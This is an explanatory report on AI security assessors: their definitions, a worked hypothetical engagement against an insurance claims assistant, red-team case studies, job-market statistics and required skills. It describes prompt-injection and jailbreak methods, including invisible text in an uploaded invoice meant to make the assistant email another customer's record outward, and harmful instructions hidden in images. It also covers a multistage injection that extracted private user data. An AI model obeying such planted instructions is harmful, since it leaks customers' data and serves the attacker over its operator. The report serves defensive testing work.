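# AI security assessors: their skills, training and market

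## What an AI security assessor does and how the specialty arose

An AI security assessor examines an AI system to find out how an attacker could misuse it, and reports the results to whoever commissioned the work. The system can be a model on its own or a product built on one, such as a customer-service chatbot or a tool that reads insurance claims. Assessors draw on two older fields, software security and machine learning, and take most of their vocabulary from them.

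The term penetration test, or pentest, comes from security and means an authorised, time-limited attack on an agreed target to find weaknesses that an intruder could exploit. Red teaming, also a security term, strictly means imitating a real attacker, often without warning the defenders, to test whether they notice and how they respond. *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026), a buyers' guide from the consultancy 7ASecurity, applies this distinction to AI. It says that a pentest looks for every weakness, while a red team pursues one targeted attack to test detection and response. Others use "AI red teaming" much more loosely, for anything from trying a list of harmful prompts to attacking a whole deployment, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) found no settled view of what the term covers. A third security term, application security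 (appsec), means finding and fixing weaknesses in software such as web applications and the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

The main machine learning concept is the large language model (LLM), which is trained to predict text. An LLM receives its operator's instructions, the customer's question and the contents of any attached document as text, and it often fails to distinguish between them. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text that makes the application follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or email. A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Many products add a guardrail, a separate filter that tries to block harmful inputs or outputs. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools such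 as email, databases or code execution, so an attacker who controls the text it receives may also control its actions.

Whether an assessor tests the model or the product matters a lot. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the data company Scale AI, reports results on 1,849 prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. The leading model with downloadable weights gave a violating answer 44% of the time, and the two best closed models did so under 1% of the time. These results are useful to someone choosing a model, but they don't show whether a product built on any of them would disclose other people's records.

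### Testing of AI and testing by AI

Vendors use the term "AI pentesting" for both attacks on AI systems and attacks by AI systems, the latter usually on ordinary websites or networks. XBOW, which sells autonomous testing, uses the term only for testing by AI in *10 Red Flags to Investigate When Evaluating AI Pentesting Vendors* (2026), but acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on what it entails. The software company Tricentis uses it for both services. Pajola, Castagnaro and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish threats where AI is the target of attacks from those where it is the means of launching them. An AI security assessor tests AI systems, and may or may not use AI to do so.

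In 2026 CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security-testing firms, created separate accreditations for firms that use AI in their penetration tests and firms that test AI systems. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST on 28 July, announced the first, and Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reported that the second launched four weeks later. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reported that ten firms were in the first cohort accredited for using AI. In November, Salivio (2026), in *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*, reported that four were in the first cohort accredited for testing it. No firm is on both lists, though that may change because these are very early cohorts. A buyer who wanted a chatbot attacked and chose from the list of ten would have been relying on the wrong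 accreditation.

The same confusion can make statistics misleading. CREST's research found that 69% of penetration testing providers already use AI. Tarre's report on the scheme for testing AI cites this figure, though it is irrelevant there. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports that 81% of providers of threat-led tests (tests modelled on particular real attackers) have gone beyond experimenting with AI. Both figures count firms that use AI as a tool, so they don't measure how many can test an AI system competently.

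Testing by AI is a substantial business of its own. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes agents that map a target, write and run exploits, read the results and change their plan without human intervention. Commercial versions keep people involved to varying degrees. Sims (2026) announced IBM's service in October in *IBM launches X-Force Advanced Proactive Security to put frontier AI to work*. In that service, experts direct the work and autonomous tests run "where it makes sense".

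### One engagement, from scope to retest

Suppose an insurer has built an assistant for its claims department. Customers upload documents (repair invoices, photographs, medical letters), and the assistant reads them, searches customer records and sends email. The numbers in this example are made up. The procedure mostly follows OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, guidance from a non-profit software security project.

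The work starts with a threat model, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defines as a description of the system, the relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise, including the people involved. For the insurer, the most likely attacker is a claimant with an ordinary account who can upload a PDF. Deciding what counts as harm is harder. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's AI red team, recommends starting from possible impacts and working back to the attacks that could cause them. The insurer's list might include a stranger receiving someone's medical letter, or the assistant promising cover that the policy excludes. A lawyer or a claims manager can say whether such a promise is binding, but training in application security or machine learning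 won't help much with that question.

Next the assessor traces the route a document takes. A parser extracts the text, an indexing step splits it into chunks and stores them, and a retriever later selects chunks to give the model. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model then calls tools, perhaps through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Most of the tests along this route are ordinary application security tests. For example, a malicious PDF might exploit the parser before any text reaches the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a flaw of this type, unrelated to the model, in an AI product that processed video. An outdated component allowed a crafted file to make the server send requests to internal systems.

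Testing permissions is also application security work, and the assessor does it without going through the model. The assessor logs in as one customer, queries the index directly, and checks whether it returns another customer's chunks. If it does, the system has failed, even if the model would not have repeated them, because the data has already crossed the boundary meant to contain it. The assessor also sends forged requests directly to the email tool to see whether it blocks outside addresses. If the only rule against writing to those addresses is a sentence in the model's instructions, a prompt injection can defeat it.

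The assessor then attacks the assistant itself, preparing a repair invoice with a line of invisible text instructing the assistant to look up another policyholder and email the record to an outside address. The assessor submits the file through the real upload form. Pasting the text into the chat would be quicker, but it would skip the filters and the retrieval step, making a failed attack hard to interpret. The assessor first confirms that the retriever returns the planted chunk, then checks whether the model follows the instruction. This requires knowledge of machine learning and search engineering, including how the system splits and ranks documents and which rewordings or encodings get past the guardrail. The assessor also tries long conversations, since a model that refuses on the first turn may comply by the tenth.

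Assessors can often work without the mathematics used in academic attacks. Many of those attacks compute gradients, which means using the model's internal parameters to calculate the most damaging change to an input. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often work just as well, and most commercial systems do not give outsiders the access that gradients require. In one of their own operations, they used handwritten injections in a little-used language to discover internal functions, planted a second injection that generated a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. This required knowledge of how models behave and how the whole system fitted together, but no calculus. Ready-made prompt lists are a poor substitute for that knowledge. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), from another consultancy, recounts how a team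 ran known jailbreak patterns against its chatbot and was satisfied with the coverage. Two days after launch, a user got past the defences with a simple variation that was not in the automated suite.

An LLM can answer the same input differently each time, so one attempt proves little. OWASP AI Exchange therefore asks for rates instead of a single pass or fail. Suppose an assessor tries 40 hidden instructions 50 times each, and eight of them work at least once, with 16 successes in all. The attack success rate is then 20% of instructions (8 of 40) or 0.8% of attempts (16 of 2,000). Either figure is nearly useless unless the report also gives the denominator.

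Small rates can also be misleading. An instruction that worked once in 50 attempts has a measured success rate of 2%. At that rate, an attacker who uploads 100 invoices has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100), if attempts are independent. An instruction that never worked in 50 attempts could still have a true success rate of nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

The assessor judges harm again when writing the report. OWASP AI Exchange suggests ranking findings about agents by, among other things, how far the agent acts on its own and whether anyone can reverse the damage. Nobody can take back an emailed medical letter, so an attack that sends one is serious even if it rarely succeeds. An alert that stopped the email in time might make the same finding tolerable. The report gives the steps to reproduce each attack and how often it succeeded in testing. It also lists what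 the assessor did not test, because a gap in coverage counts as a finding.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designing the repair on the assumption that a model fed untrusted input can produce any output. The insurer should therefore restrict the email tool to addresses already on file and treat better wording in the instructions as extra protection. The assessor then repeats the attacks against the repaired system.

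### From adversarial examples to agents

Accounts of how this work began differ. In a column for SC Media, the founder of Microsoft's AI red team treats AI red teaming as another name for adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models, and recalls that its early researchers were neglected within computer science. Typical attacks in that field include altering inputs to mislead a classifier, poisoning training data and stealing the model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) instead presents AI red teaming as a specialised branch of the red teaming that security professionals already did.

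Microsoft's history fits both stories. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the team grew out of the company's existing red teaming, became official in 2018, and at first looked for traditional vulnerabilities and ways to evade older machine learning models. Microsoft gave the same founding year in August 2023, and so does the team's founder. All three accounts come from people at the company, so they don't independently confirm the date, but there is no obvious reason to doubt it. In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on AI-related threats, also proposed red teams for adversarial machine learning. It raised the question of what skills people need to undermine AI systems and how far those overlap with the skills needed to build them.

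In 2020 Microsoft worked with the research organisation MITRE and others to give security analysts a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and released Counterfit, a tool that automates such attacks. But Bullwinkel and colleagues say that in 2021 the team focused mainly on application security.

Language models changed the job and widened red teaming well beyond its traditional meaning in security. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search engine with an LLM attached, in February 2023. Microsoft says dozens of security and responsible-AI experts spent hundreds of hours probing Bing Chat before its release, in addition to separate testing of the underlying GPT-4 model. They looked for harmful content as well as security holes, and considered failures that ordinary users might trigger by accident. By October 2024 Microsoft's red team had carried out more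 than 80 operations covering over 100 products, with software generating many of the attacks.

During 2023 the practice also became public. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA published descriptions of their approaches, and thousands of people attacked chatbots at the DEF CON hacker conference in August. In October a US executive order officially defined AI red teaming as organised testing that looks for a system's weaknesses, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' cooperation. *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, an essay by a developer of testing tools, points out that in security terms this is closer to a pentest. *AVISE* (2026), a paper on testing frameworks, says that a US executive order and the EU AI Act make adversarial testing necessary for AI systems. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

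The move to agents in 2025 and 2026 has made the work more like conventional security testing again. An agent with access to a mailbox and a database has privileges, and security testers have long dealt with the effects of overly broad privileges. The CREST standard for testing AI covers memory, tools, data sources and downstream systems as well as the model, and a firm must hold or apply for ordinary penetration testing accreditation to qualify. OWASP AI Exchange divides an agent test into four layers, of which only the first is mainly about prompts: the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and communication between agents.

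### Five kinds of assessor

In-house staff work for the company that makes the product. They can see the code and test before launch, but they do not necessarily repair what they find. At Microsoft, the red team passes an issue to a measurement team, which judges how serious it is, and then other groups deal with it.

Consultants test a client's system for a fee. Some specialize in penetration testing, such as the New Zealand-founded firm Capture The Bug, and others are large professional-services firms. In a brochure, KPMG offers a review of architecture and data flows, line-by-line code review, scoring of prompt injections and manual penetration testing, which is broadly similar to the insurer's engagement.

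Product startups sell software that runs attacks automatically. BotGauge (2026) advertises more than 200 attack strategies and turns each failure into a test that runs on every later release. The essayist on security theatre, who has built such tools, considers them a sensible first step and compares them to vulnerability scanners, but thinks the hard part is imagining how a specific system could go wrong in ways no checklist covers.

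In red teaming contests, people attack AI systems for prizes. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its contest in October 2026 with agents as the targets and $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

Freelancers take on tasks for AI developers, sometimes because they know a language or a technical field that the in-house team lacks. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced a network of outside specialists for this reason, along with gifts to 18 university labs. One person can belong to several of the five kinds. For example, a consultant may enter contests at weekends, and a good result may lead to a job.

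The public evidence differs by group. Employers describe in-house work in job postings and in papers they choose to publish. Clients usually keep consultants' reports confidential, so the public sources on consultants are service descriptions, price lists and accreditation records. Startups announce funding and acquisitions, but their product claims are advertising until someone else repeats the tests. Contests offer the most countable data because the organiser can log every attempt, including failures, but the organiser also chooses the targets and rules. The main sources on freelancers are interviews with them and reporting on their working conditions.

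Exam specifications, workforce surveys and the test results that developers publish with their models cover more than one of these groups, as do trials in which AI models do the testing. Much of this material comes from organisations with something to sell. The best check on it is a controlled retest, in which researchers attack a supposedly secure system again and adapt their attacks to its defences.

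## Demand for assessors in job postings and workforce surveys

In the most careful public count of AI security jobs, the SANS Institute found hundreds of openings, only some of them for assessors. SANS, which sells security training, screened 10,643 postings in September 2026 for its careers guide, though most were presumably not AI jobs (SANS Institute, 2026). It named an employer only after finding the posting on a public career site or hiring system and reading it individually. *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) reported from SANS's tracker of open roles that businesses were seeking "hundreds" of AI security specialists.

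SANS sorts AI security work into ten roles. Employers hire for four under distinct titles: AI/ML security engineer, AI red team engineer, AI security architect, and AI governance and security risk lead. Five more are existing security jobs that have picked up AI duties, and no employer has yet given the last one a title. The AI red team engineer is the closest match to an assessor, though a penetration tester with AI duties might spend much of the week on the same tasks. SANS concludes that most of this market resembles jobs people already hold, which is plausible because much of an AI security assessment is ordinary application security.

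SANS has also given much larger numbers. In SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), chief AI officer Rob T. Lee reports finding more than 2,500 active postings for AI/ML security engineers on job platforms in March. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* cites a SANS claim of "thousands" of AI security positions, based on UK vacancies on LinkedIn. The "hundreds" figure is more reliable as a count of specialist jobs, because a job platform search returns every posting that matches the search terms, including duplicates. The tracker probably misses some employers, but it would have to miss most of them for the true number to reach the thousands.

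Duplicate job adverts are easy to find. OpenAI lists *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products*, apparently a single vacancy, on more than one page of its careers site, with San Francisco first among the locations on one page and remote work first on another. Other job boards carried DeepMind's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team* (2026), and on one of them the advert opens with a paragraph about building 2D and 3D games to test agents, apparently pasted in from another job. A job site marked *AI Red Teamer*, from the small contractor 10a Labs, as "Reposted". The *Expression of Interest* from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, is a standing invitation to apply that isn't tied to a particular vacancy.

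Counting adverts can understate demand too. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert invites applicants at every level from junior to principal, so it may fill several posts. A count of adverts also can't show how many led to a hire.

Job board categories are also loose. Around May 2026, a specialist board listed 20 openings under *AI Red Teaming & Offensive Security*, half of them at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Judging by their titles, only about half of the 20 involved attacking AI systems. The others included ordinary offensive security jobs at the trading app Robinhood and a job building an AI agent for penetration testing.

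In its *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), the recruitment company CyberSN counted 235,786 US cybersecurity postings from January to September, after removing duplicates. Offensive roles, which include penetration testers, red teamers and application security engineers, made up 4.6% of these, and 23.3% of the offensive postings mentioned AI or machine learning. That is about 2,500 postings in nine months, or 280 a month, and many were presumably for people who use AI to attack ordinary systems. Some jobs testing AI will be in other categories, such as research, so the number of assessor postings could be higher. Even so, these figures make it unlikely that there are many thousands of open jobs for assessors.

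### "AI skills" mostly means using AI

A much larger and more publicized figure comes from the AI Workforce Consortium, which reports in Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) that 28.5% of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries required AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier. Cisco founded the consortium in 2024 with Google, IBM, Microsoft, the job site Indeed and others, according to *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026).

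These employers are mostly not looking for assessors. One of the consortium's main examples is the analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), who watches a company's systems for intrusions. The new skills in that job include supervising AI agents, checking their output, hunting for threats with AI assistance, and recognising and responding to prompt injection. An analyst could have all of these skills without ever attacking an AI system.

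The consortium's figures for postings tagged as involving agents are more relevant to assessors. AI red teaming appears in 27% of these postings, behind Python (55%), prompt and context engineering (46%) and the security of AI models (42%). Multiplying that 27% by the 28.5% of security postings that require AI skills would not give a valid estimate of the share of security jobs that involve AI red teaming, because the two groups of postings are different. A posting may also list red teaming as one of many skills for a job that is mainly about something else.

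SANS Institute (2026) surveyed 536 practitioners and found that 61% now use AI in red team work. Like CREST's figure for penetration testing providers, this measures the use of AI as a tool, not demand for people who assess AI systems.

The consortium and CyberSN also disagree about the overall market. The consortium found 9.5% more cybersecurity postings than a year earlier, while CyberSN found 26.4% fewer. Both could be right, because they looked at different countries, months and job sites. CyberSN's drop is also large partly because its 2025 count was unusually high. Its 2026 count is less than 4% below its 2024 count.

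CyberSN found AI terms in 14.6% of postings, which is about half the consortium's share and slightly lower than a year earlier, though the monthly share had reached 20% by September. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26.4% as AI Roles Grow* (Curry, 2026) gives the impression that AI jobs grew while postings overall fell. CyberSN's percentages imply that the number of postings mentioning AI also fell, from about 48,000 to 34,000.

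Offensive roles were a partial exception, since the share of postings mentioning AI rose by 4.8 points. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, postings fell by 26.6% for penetration testers and 12.4% for red teamers, but rose by 9.9% for application security engineers. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, but the pattern is roughly consistent with employers adding AI duties to existing offensive jobs more than creating new ones.

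The consortium found that postings with senior titles rose by 65%, while those with junior titles rose by 5.9%. However, only 6.7% of postings had a senior title and 0.7% a junior one. The remaining 92.6% must have grown by between 5% and 7%, depending on which period those shares describe. The consortium used titles because few postings state the years of experience required, and it acknowledges that employers choose titles partly for marketing. These figures are therefore weak evidence that employers are becoming less willing to hire beginners, and they aren't specific to AI security.

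### Surveys and the supposed shortage

SANS and GIAC, its certification arm, surveyed 947 people for their 2026 workforce report. Of these, 72% worked in security leadership, 16% in human resources and 12% in both, and 56% were in North America. The results therefore mostly reflect what managers think of their teams. People who already deal with SANS were also probably more likely to respond.

SANS Institute asked respondents to choose between "not having the right staff" and "not enough staff", and 60% chose the first and 40% the second. The headline result, that 60% of organisations say their teams lack the right skills, comes from this question, which apparently had no option for managers who were happy with their team. The result is decent evidence that managers worry more about skills than about headcount, but it doesn't show that 60% of teams are inadequate.

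Other results depend just as much on what the survey asked. SANS says 16% of organisations reported that AI had reduced their headcount. SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026) reports from the same survey that only 39% had seen no AI-related role reductions. Perhaps many organisations cut some roles and added others.

Among organisations adding AI roles, SANS found that 34% had added AI/ML security specialists, 32% AI security engineers and 30% AI governance analysts. The shares of all organisations must be lower. Any of the three jobs could involve some assessment, but assessment is not the main purpose of any of them.

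SANS also has a commercial reason to prefer a skills shortage over a staff shortage as the answer to its main question, since training does little to fix a lack of staff. Its careers guide matches every role to a SANS course and a GIAC certification, and its survey found that certifications are the most common way to validate skills, at 64%. The consortium has similar interests, because its members include the education company Pearson and aim to train 130 million people. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but no one without a commercial interest has produced a comparable count of assessors.

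Cisco surveyed 8,000 security leaders in May 2026, and 53% chose securing complex, autonomous AI systems as a top skill for entry-level staff in 2030. They were forecasting needs in a broad area of work, so their answers don't show that employers lack assessors today.

Claims of a vast shortage usually concern cybersecurity as a whole. Lee criticised the industry for saying that millions of cybersecurity jobs are unfilled. Whether or not that is true, the figure has little to do with assessors. FortHire's *Who's Hiring in Security This Week* (2026) found 3,208 new security and compliance roles at 1,075 employers in one week from late October. Hundreds of openings for all kinds of AI security specialist would be a small part of a market that size.

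There could be a shortage of assessors even if there are few openings. If only a few dozen people could do the work well, a few hundred vacancies would be very hard to fill. SANS found that 55% of senior security hires take six months or longer, but gave no separate figure for AI specialists. Job postings also leave out demand from companies that pay a consultant for a few weeks' testing, and from companies that need testing but haven't realised it.

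### What employers offer to pay

Advertised pay for jobs attacking AI systems varies about fivefold, even among a handful of employers. This comparison uses the postings above, DeepMind's *Security Lead, Agentic Red Team* (2026) and 10a Labs' *AI Red Teamer, Cyber*. The DeepMind figures come from copies of the posting on a job board, and the others come from the employers' own pages.

| Employer and job | Level | Advertised pay |
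|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, offensive security engineer for agents | Principal, 7+ years | $347,000–$490,000 plus equity |
| DeepMind, security lead, agentic red team | Team lead | $248,000–$349,000 |
| DeepMind, security engineer, agentic red team | Senior | $166,000–$244,000 |
| AI Security Institute, misuse red team | Junior to principal | £65,000–£145,000 |
| 10a Labs, AI red teamer (cyber) | 2–5 years | $100,000–$120,000 plus bonus |
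| 10a Labs, AI red teamer | 2–4 years | $70,000–$90,000 plus possible bonuses |

Seniority explains part of the gap, but the jobs also differ a lot. OpenAI wants someone who can review code, break into web applications and cloud services, and find weaknesses such as prompt injection and unsafe tool use. It asks for experience with the security of AI systems but treats a background in AI or data science as a bonus. Similarly, the better-paid 10a Labs job requires familiarity with conventional security tools, while experience of testing AI is only preferred.

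The other 10a Labs job instead calls for a second language and basic scripting, and accepts experience in trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. A linguist who had worked in content moderation could be a good candidate, but would have little chance at OpenAI. A similar advert from 10a Labs offered just $60,000–$70,000. These are among the few postings that someone with two years' experience could realistically apply for.

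The AI Security Institute's misuse red team, which attacks the safeguards of frontier models, seeks researchers with experience of large language models and publications at leading machine learning venues. The top salary, worth about $194,000, is well below the bottom of OpenAI's range, although London and US salaries aren't directly comparable. Nearly half of it is a technical allowance, without which the institute's most senior red teamers would earn £74,605. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, which narrows the gap with OpenAI a little.

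Anthropic's ranges are wider still. The job board listed research posts on its Frontier Red Team at $320,000–$850,000. Much of this work is finding out what models can do, so the top figure is a poor guide to what someone testing a company's chatbot could earn.

This comparison is weakest for consultancies. Google's *Red Team Security Consultant*, an advert for its security consultancy Mandiant, describes conventional tests of networks, websites, mobile apps and wireless systems, and refers applicants to a recruiter for the pay range in their location. It also states that the pay in Google's US postings excludes bonuses and equity. Equity could be a large part of total pay at a frontier lab, so the table may well understate the gap between the labs and other employers.

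Published salary guides tend to quote higher pay than the contractor's adverts. ITPro's article gives a figure of up to $220,000 for an AI red team specialist, in dollars although SANS's claim about vacancies concerned the UK. GSDC sells a certification programme for these jobs. Its *The full AI cybersecurity jobs brief* puts a junior "GenAI Red Teamer" at $152,000 and a lead at $305,000, including bonus and equity. The junior figure is roughly twice what 10a Labs offers people with two to four years' experience.

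The consortium found that the median advertised salary in US postings requiring AI skills was 14.9% above the median for all US cybersecurity postings. The difference may partly reflect more senior jobs or richer companies, since the comparison doesn't adjust for either. The figure also mostly covers people who use AI, so it doesn't measure a premium for being able to attack it.

### Attempts to define the job

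Assessors are harder to count because employers don't agree on what to call them. The main US reference is the NICE framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains to describe cybersecurity work in standard terms. SANS found that 56% of organisations use NICE or its European counterpart to define roles, up from 46% in 2025.

Cisco notes that the NICE framework has a competency area for AI security. A competency area is a set of related knowledge and skills that people in many jobs may need, whereas the framework describes the jobs themselves as work roles. The AI security entry can therefore help an employer decide what a penetration tester or security architect should know about AI. It doesn't establish the AI security assessor as an occupation, so an employer could follow it closely without advertising for one.

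ISC2, a non-profit association that certifies security professionals, announced a Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition on 20 October 2026. Its chief executive, Scott Beale, told Poireault (2026), in *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*, that banks and hospitals still describe these jobs very differently. The coalition aims to bring together employers, standards bodies and possibly governments. It will produce toolkits for writing job descriptions, hiring staff and preparing candidates, and will leave new standards and frameworks to others.

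ISC2 planned the first meeting for November. Beale hopes to have toolkits ready by spring 2027, with some companies trying them out. He said much remains uncertain, including which skills will matter most and how AI will affect overall demand for security staff. ISC2 is also developing its own AI security certification. Beale expects it to help define some of the new roles, which would mean ISC2 had helped write job descriptions in which employers ask for a qualification it sells.

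## The skills the work requires, according to practitioners

Job adverts list the skills employers want, which can differ from those the work requires. The main public evidence about the work comes from two interview studies and an account by Microsoft's AI red team. At least 23 of the 39 people interviewed were students or university researchers, so the studies are better evidence about testing models than about testing clients' products.

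### Red teamers in Chinese organisations

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work on generative AI. They recruited through social networks and referrals from participants, and sorted the transcripts into themes. They left out two people who tested AI for textile factories because that work did not involve harm to users, so the sample leans towards people who look for harmful content. Ten of the 17 worked at technology companies, five were university researchers and two worked on government projects. More than half had under a year's experience.

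Participants often described employers getting in the way of their work. Eleven said testing began only once the software was built, and four said it came just before release. A serious finding at that stage can delay the launch, so managers have a reason not to want one. On the fifth day of an exercise, one tester's boss hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. Another team, testing weather prediction software, got into the back end and paused the sensors that fed the AI system. The team's leaders eventually ordered the attacks to stop. These are the testers' accounts, and their managers might describe the events differently.

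Some of the jobs required very little skill. At a social media platform, each member of a four-person team checked a comment-writing bot against a different set of keywords. A tester of a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand restricted terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Years of this work would not necessarily prepare someone to test the insurer's claims assistant.

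Employers did not always assign work by skill. On one project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and on another, the red team was four part-time interns. One participant said managers had gradually moved all testing for AI-generated pornography to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

Knowing the system well can also be a disadvantage. One participant said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws where the developers have already built defences. If that is right, it is a reason to bring in outsiders.

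### Researchers who build test datasets

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts meant to make models misbehave. They searched public repositories of datasets and papers, found 107 eligible people and invited 76. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, one was an undergraduate and one was in high school. Only three came from industry. They excluded work on security exploits and code generation, so the study covers almost nothing about databases, permissions or servers.

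The study is more useful on how people's training affects their testing. Twenty participants treated red teaming as a search problem, aiming to find as many different successful prompts as possible. They cared about attack success rates and how much of the space of possible prompts they had covered. The other two, who had backgrounds in language processing, treated it as a classification problem, aiming to detect outputs that match a label such as hate speech. With a split of 20 to two, the evidence linking background to approach is only suggestive.

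The participants' experience also had gaps. Nineteen had studied only single prompts, not longer conversations. None had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming, although one remarked that judging instructions for making poison gas requires a professional. The same participant disliked work that amounted to rewriting prompts because he thought it contributed little technically. Rewriting prompts is a large part of an assessor's job, though his view is reasonable for someone who needs to publish machine learning papers.

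### Microsoft's case series

Microsoft's report is closer to commercial work. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five of their team's operations in detail:

- The team put harmful instructions inside an image to get past a model's refusals.
- They connected a jailbroken model to speech software to make an automated scammer.
- They played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond.
- They sent prompts such as "a secretary" to an image generator 50 times each and recorded the gender of the people it drew.
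- They attacked the video-processing product with the outdated component.

Only the video case, one of five, involves an ordinary software flaw. Microsoft chose which cases to publish and does not report how often its operations found each kind of flaw, so the cases do not show what share of the problems in AI products are ordinary ones.

Two of the report's eight lessons deal substantially with ordinary software. One is to favor simple attacks on the whole system over mathematical attacks on the model. The other is that people discussing AI security often overlook existing vulnerabilities, such as outdated components and passwords left in code.

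In multiple operations, the team also needed subject experts to assess content that neither its own members nor an LLM could judge. It found that LLMs could handle simple questions, such as whether an answer contained hate speech, but were less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

The evidence on languages is more mixed. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that safety training done only in English carried over surprisingly well. The team says less widely used languages need more study.

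The report covers work up to October 2024, before agents were widespread. Scale AI's November 2026 guide is more current, though Scale sells testing. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, since attackers use it that way. They also recommend having cybersecurity experts judge whether the results are dangerous, and they count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. An assessor following this advice has to know what defenders normally ask for as well as what attackers want.

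### A map of six skills

Together, these sources suggest six skills that an assessment needs, though one person need not have them all.

| Skill | Use in an assessment | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Web and cloud security | Testing uploads, databases, servers and network traffic | Testing only the chat window |
| How language models process text | Choosing attacks that suit the model | Running a fixed list of prompts and trusting the refusals |
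| Agents and their permissions | Tracing which data and tools an attacker could reach | Reporting an odd answer but missing the action it could trigger |
| Basic statistics | Repeating attempts and checking the scoring | Treating a fluke as reliable, or a rare failure as absent |
| Harm expertise | Deciding whether an output could hurt someone | Ranking findings by how shocking they look |
| Report writing | Stating the conditions, evidence and consequences | Leaving the client unable to reproduce or repair the flaw |

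Testers and clients rarely publicise their failed assessments, so most published cases show what a skilled tester found and a less skilled one would probably have missed.

A leak in encrypted traffic from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, which Bullwinkel and colleagues cite from other researchers, shows why assessors need web and cloud security skills. Chatbots often send a reply in small pieces as the model produces them. Encryption hid the text but not the length of each piece, and an eavesdropper could use those lengths to reconstruct replies. The flaw was in how the replies were sent, so prompting the model would not have revealed it.

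Knowing how models process input helps an assessor decide what to try. In Microsoft's image case, the model usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the same kind of request appeared in a picture. A tester who used only text would have rated the model much safer than it was. This knowledge also saves time. Larger models can often decode instructions in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but a smaller model may be unable to, in which case there is no point testing it with encoded attacks. NVISO's account of the team that trusted a list of known jailbreaks describes one of the few reported cases of an assessment failing for lack of this knowledge.

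Sander Schulhoff, an AI researcher who ran an early prompt injection contest, said on Lenny's Podcast (2025) to assume that a user can trick an AI agent into leaking any data it can access and taking any action it can perform. For the insurer's assistant, this means listing every record and tool available to it before writing any prompts. Microsoft's team has used instructions hidden in documents to extract private data in a variety of operations. Those operations succeeded, however, and neither interview study describes an assessment that failed because the tester didn't understand permissions.

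Statistics matter partly because the scoring can be unreliable, as well as the model. One of the dataset builders interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that an automated judge could give different scores to the same prompt. Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort a low success rate. If 16 of 2,000 attempts really succeed (0.8%), and the judge catches all of them but wrongly flags 2% of the failures, it adds about 40 false successes to the 16 real ones and raises the measured rate to 2.8%. The insurer's assessor can avoid this by checking the mail log to see whether the email went out, but there is no equivalent log for whether an answer was harmful.

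Prompt collections can also cover less than their size suggests. Another participant found that a widely used dataset listed more than 100 harmful actions, but many were the same action reworded. A tester learns much less when a model refuses 20 versions of one request than when it refuses 20 different requests.

Testers often need expertise in the relevant harm to judge whether an attack has succeeded. If a model gives bomb-making instructions that would not work, some testers count the attack as a success because the model engaged with the request, while others count only accurate instructions. One participant removed 100 copyright prompts from a standard benchmark because he disagreed with its view of copyright. Failures are also hard to identify when nobody has said what the model should do. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* reports that organisers of the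 DEF CON hacker conference made this complaint, calling the documentation of models' intended behaviour "fragmented".

Subject experts can be wrong about AI products too, because they may not know how people behave when talking to a machine. A company interviewed by Ren and colleagues brought in psychologists to advise on a therapy chatbot. The psychologists recommended standard questionnaires, but these often confused or annoyed users when they came from a chatbot, and the company eventually shortened them.

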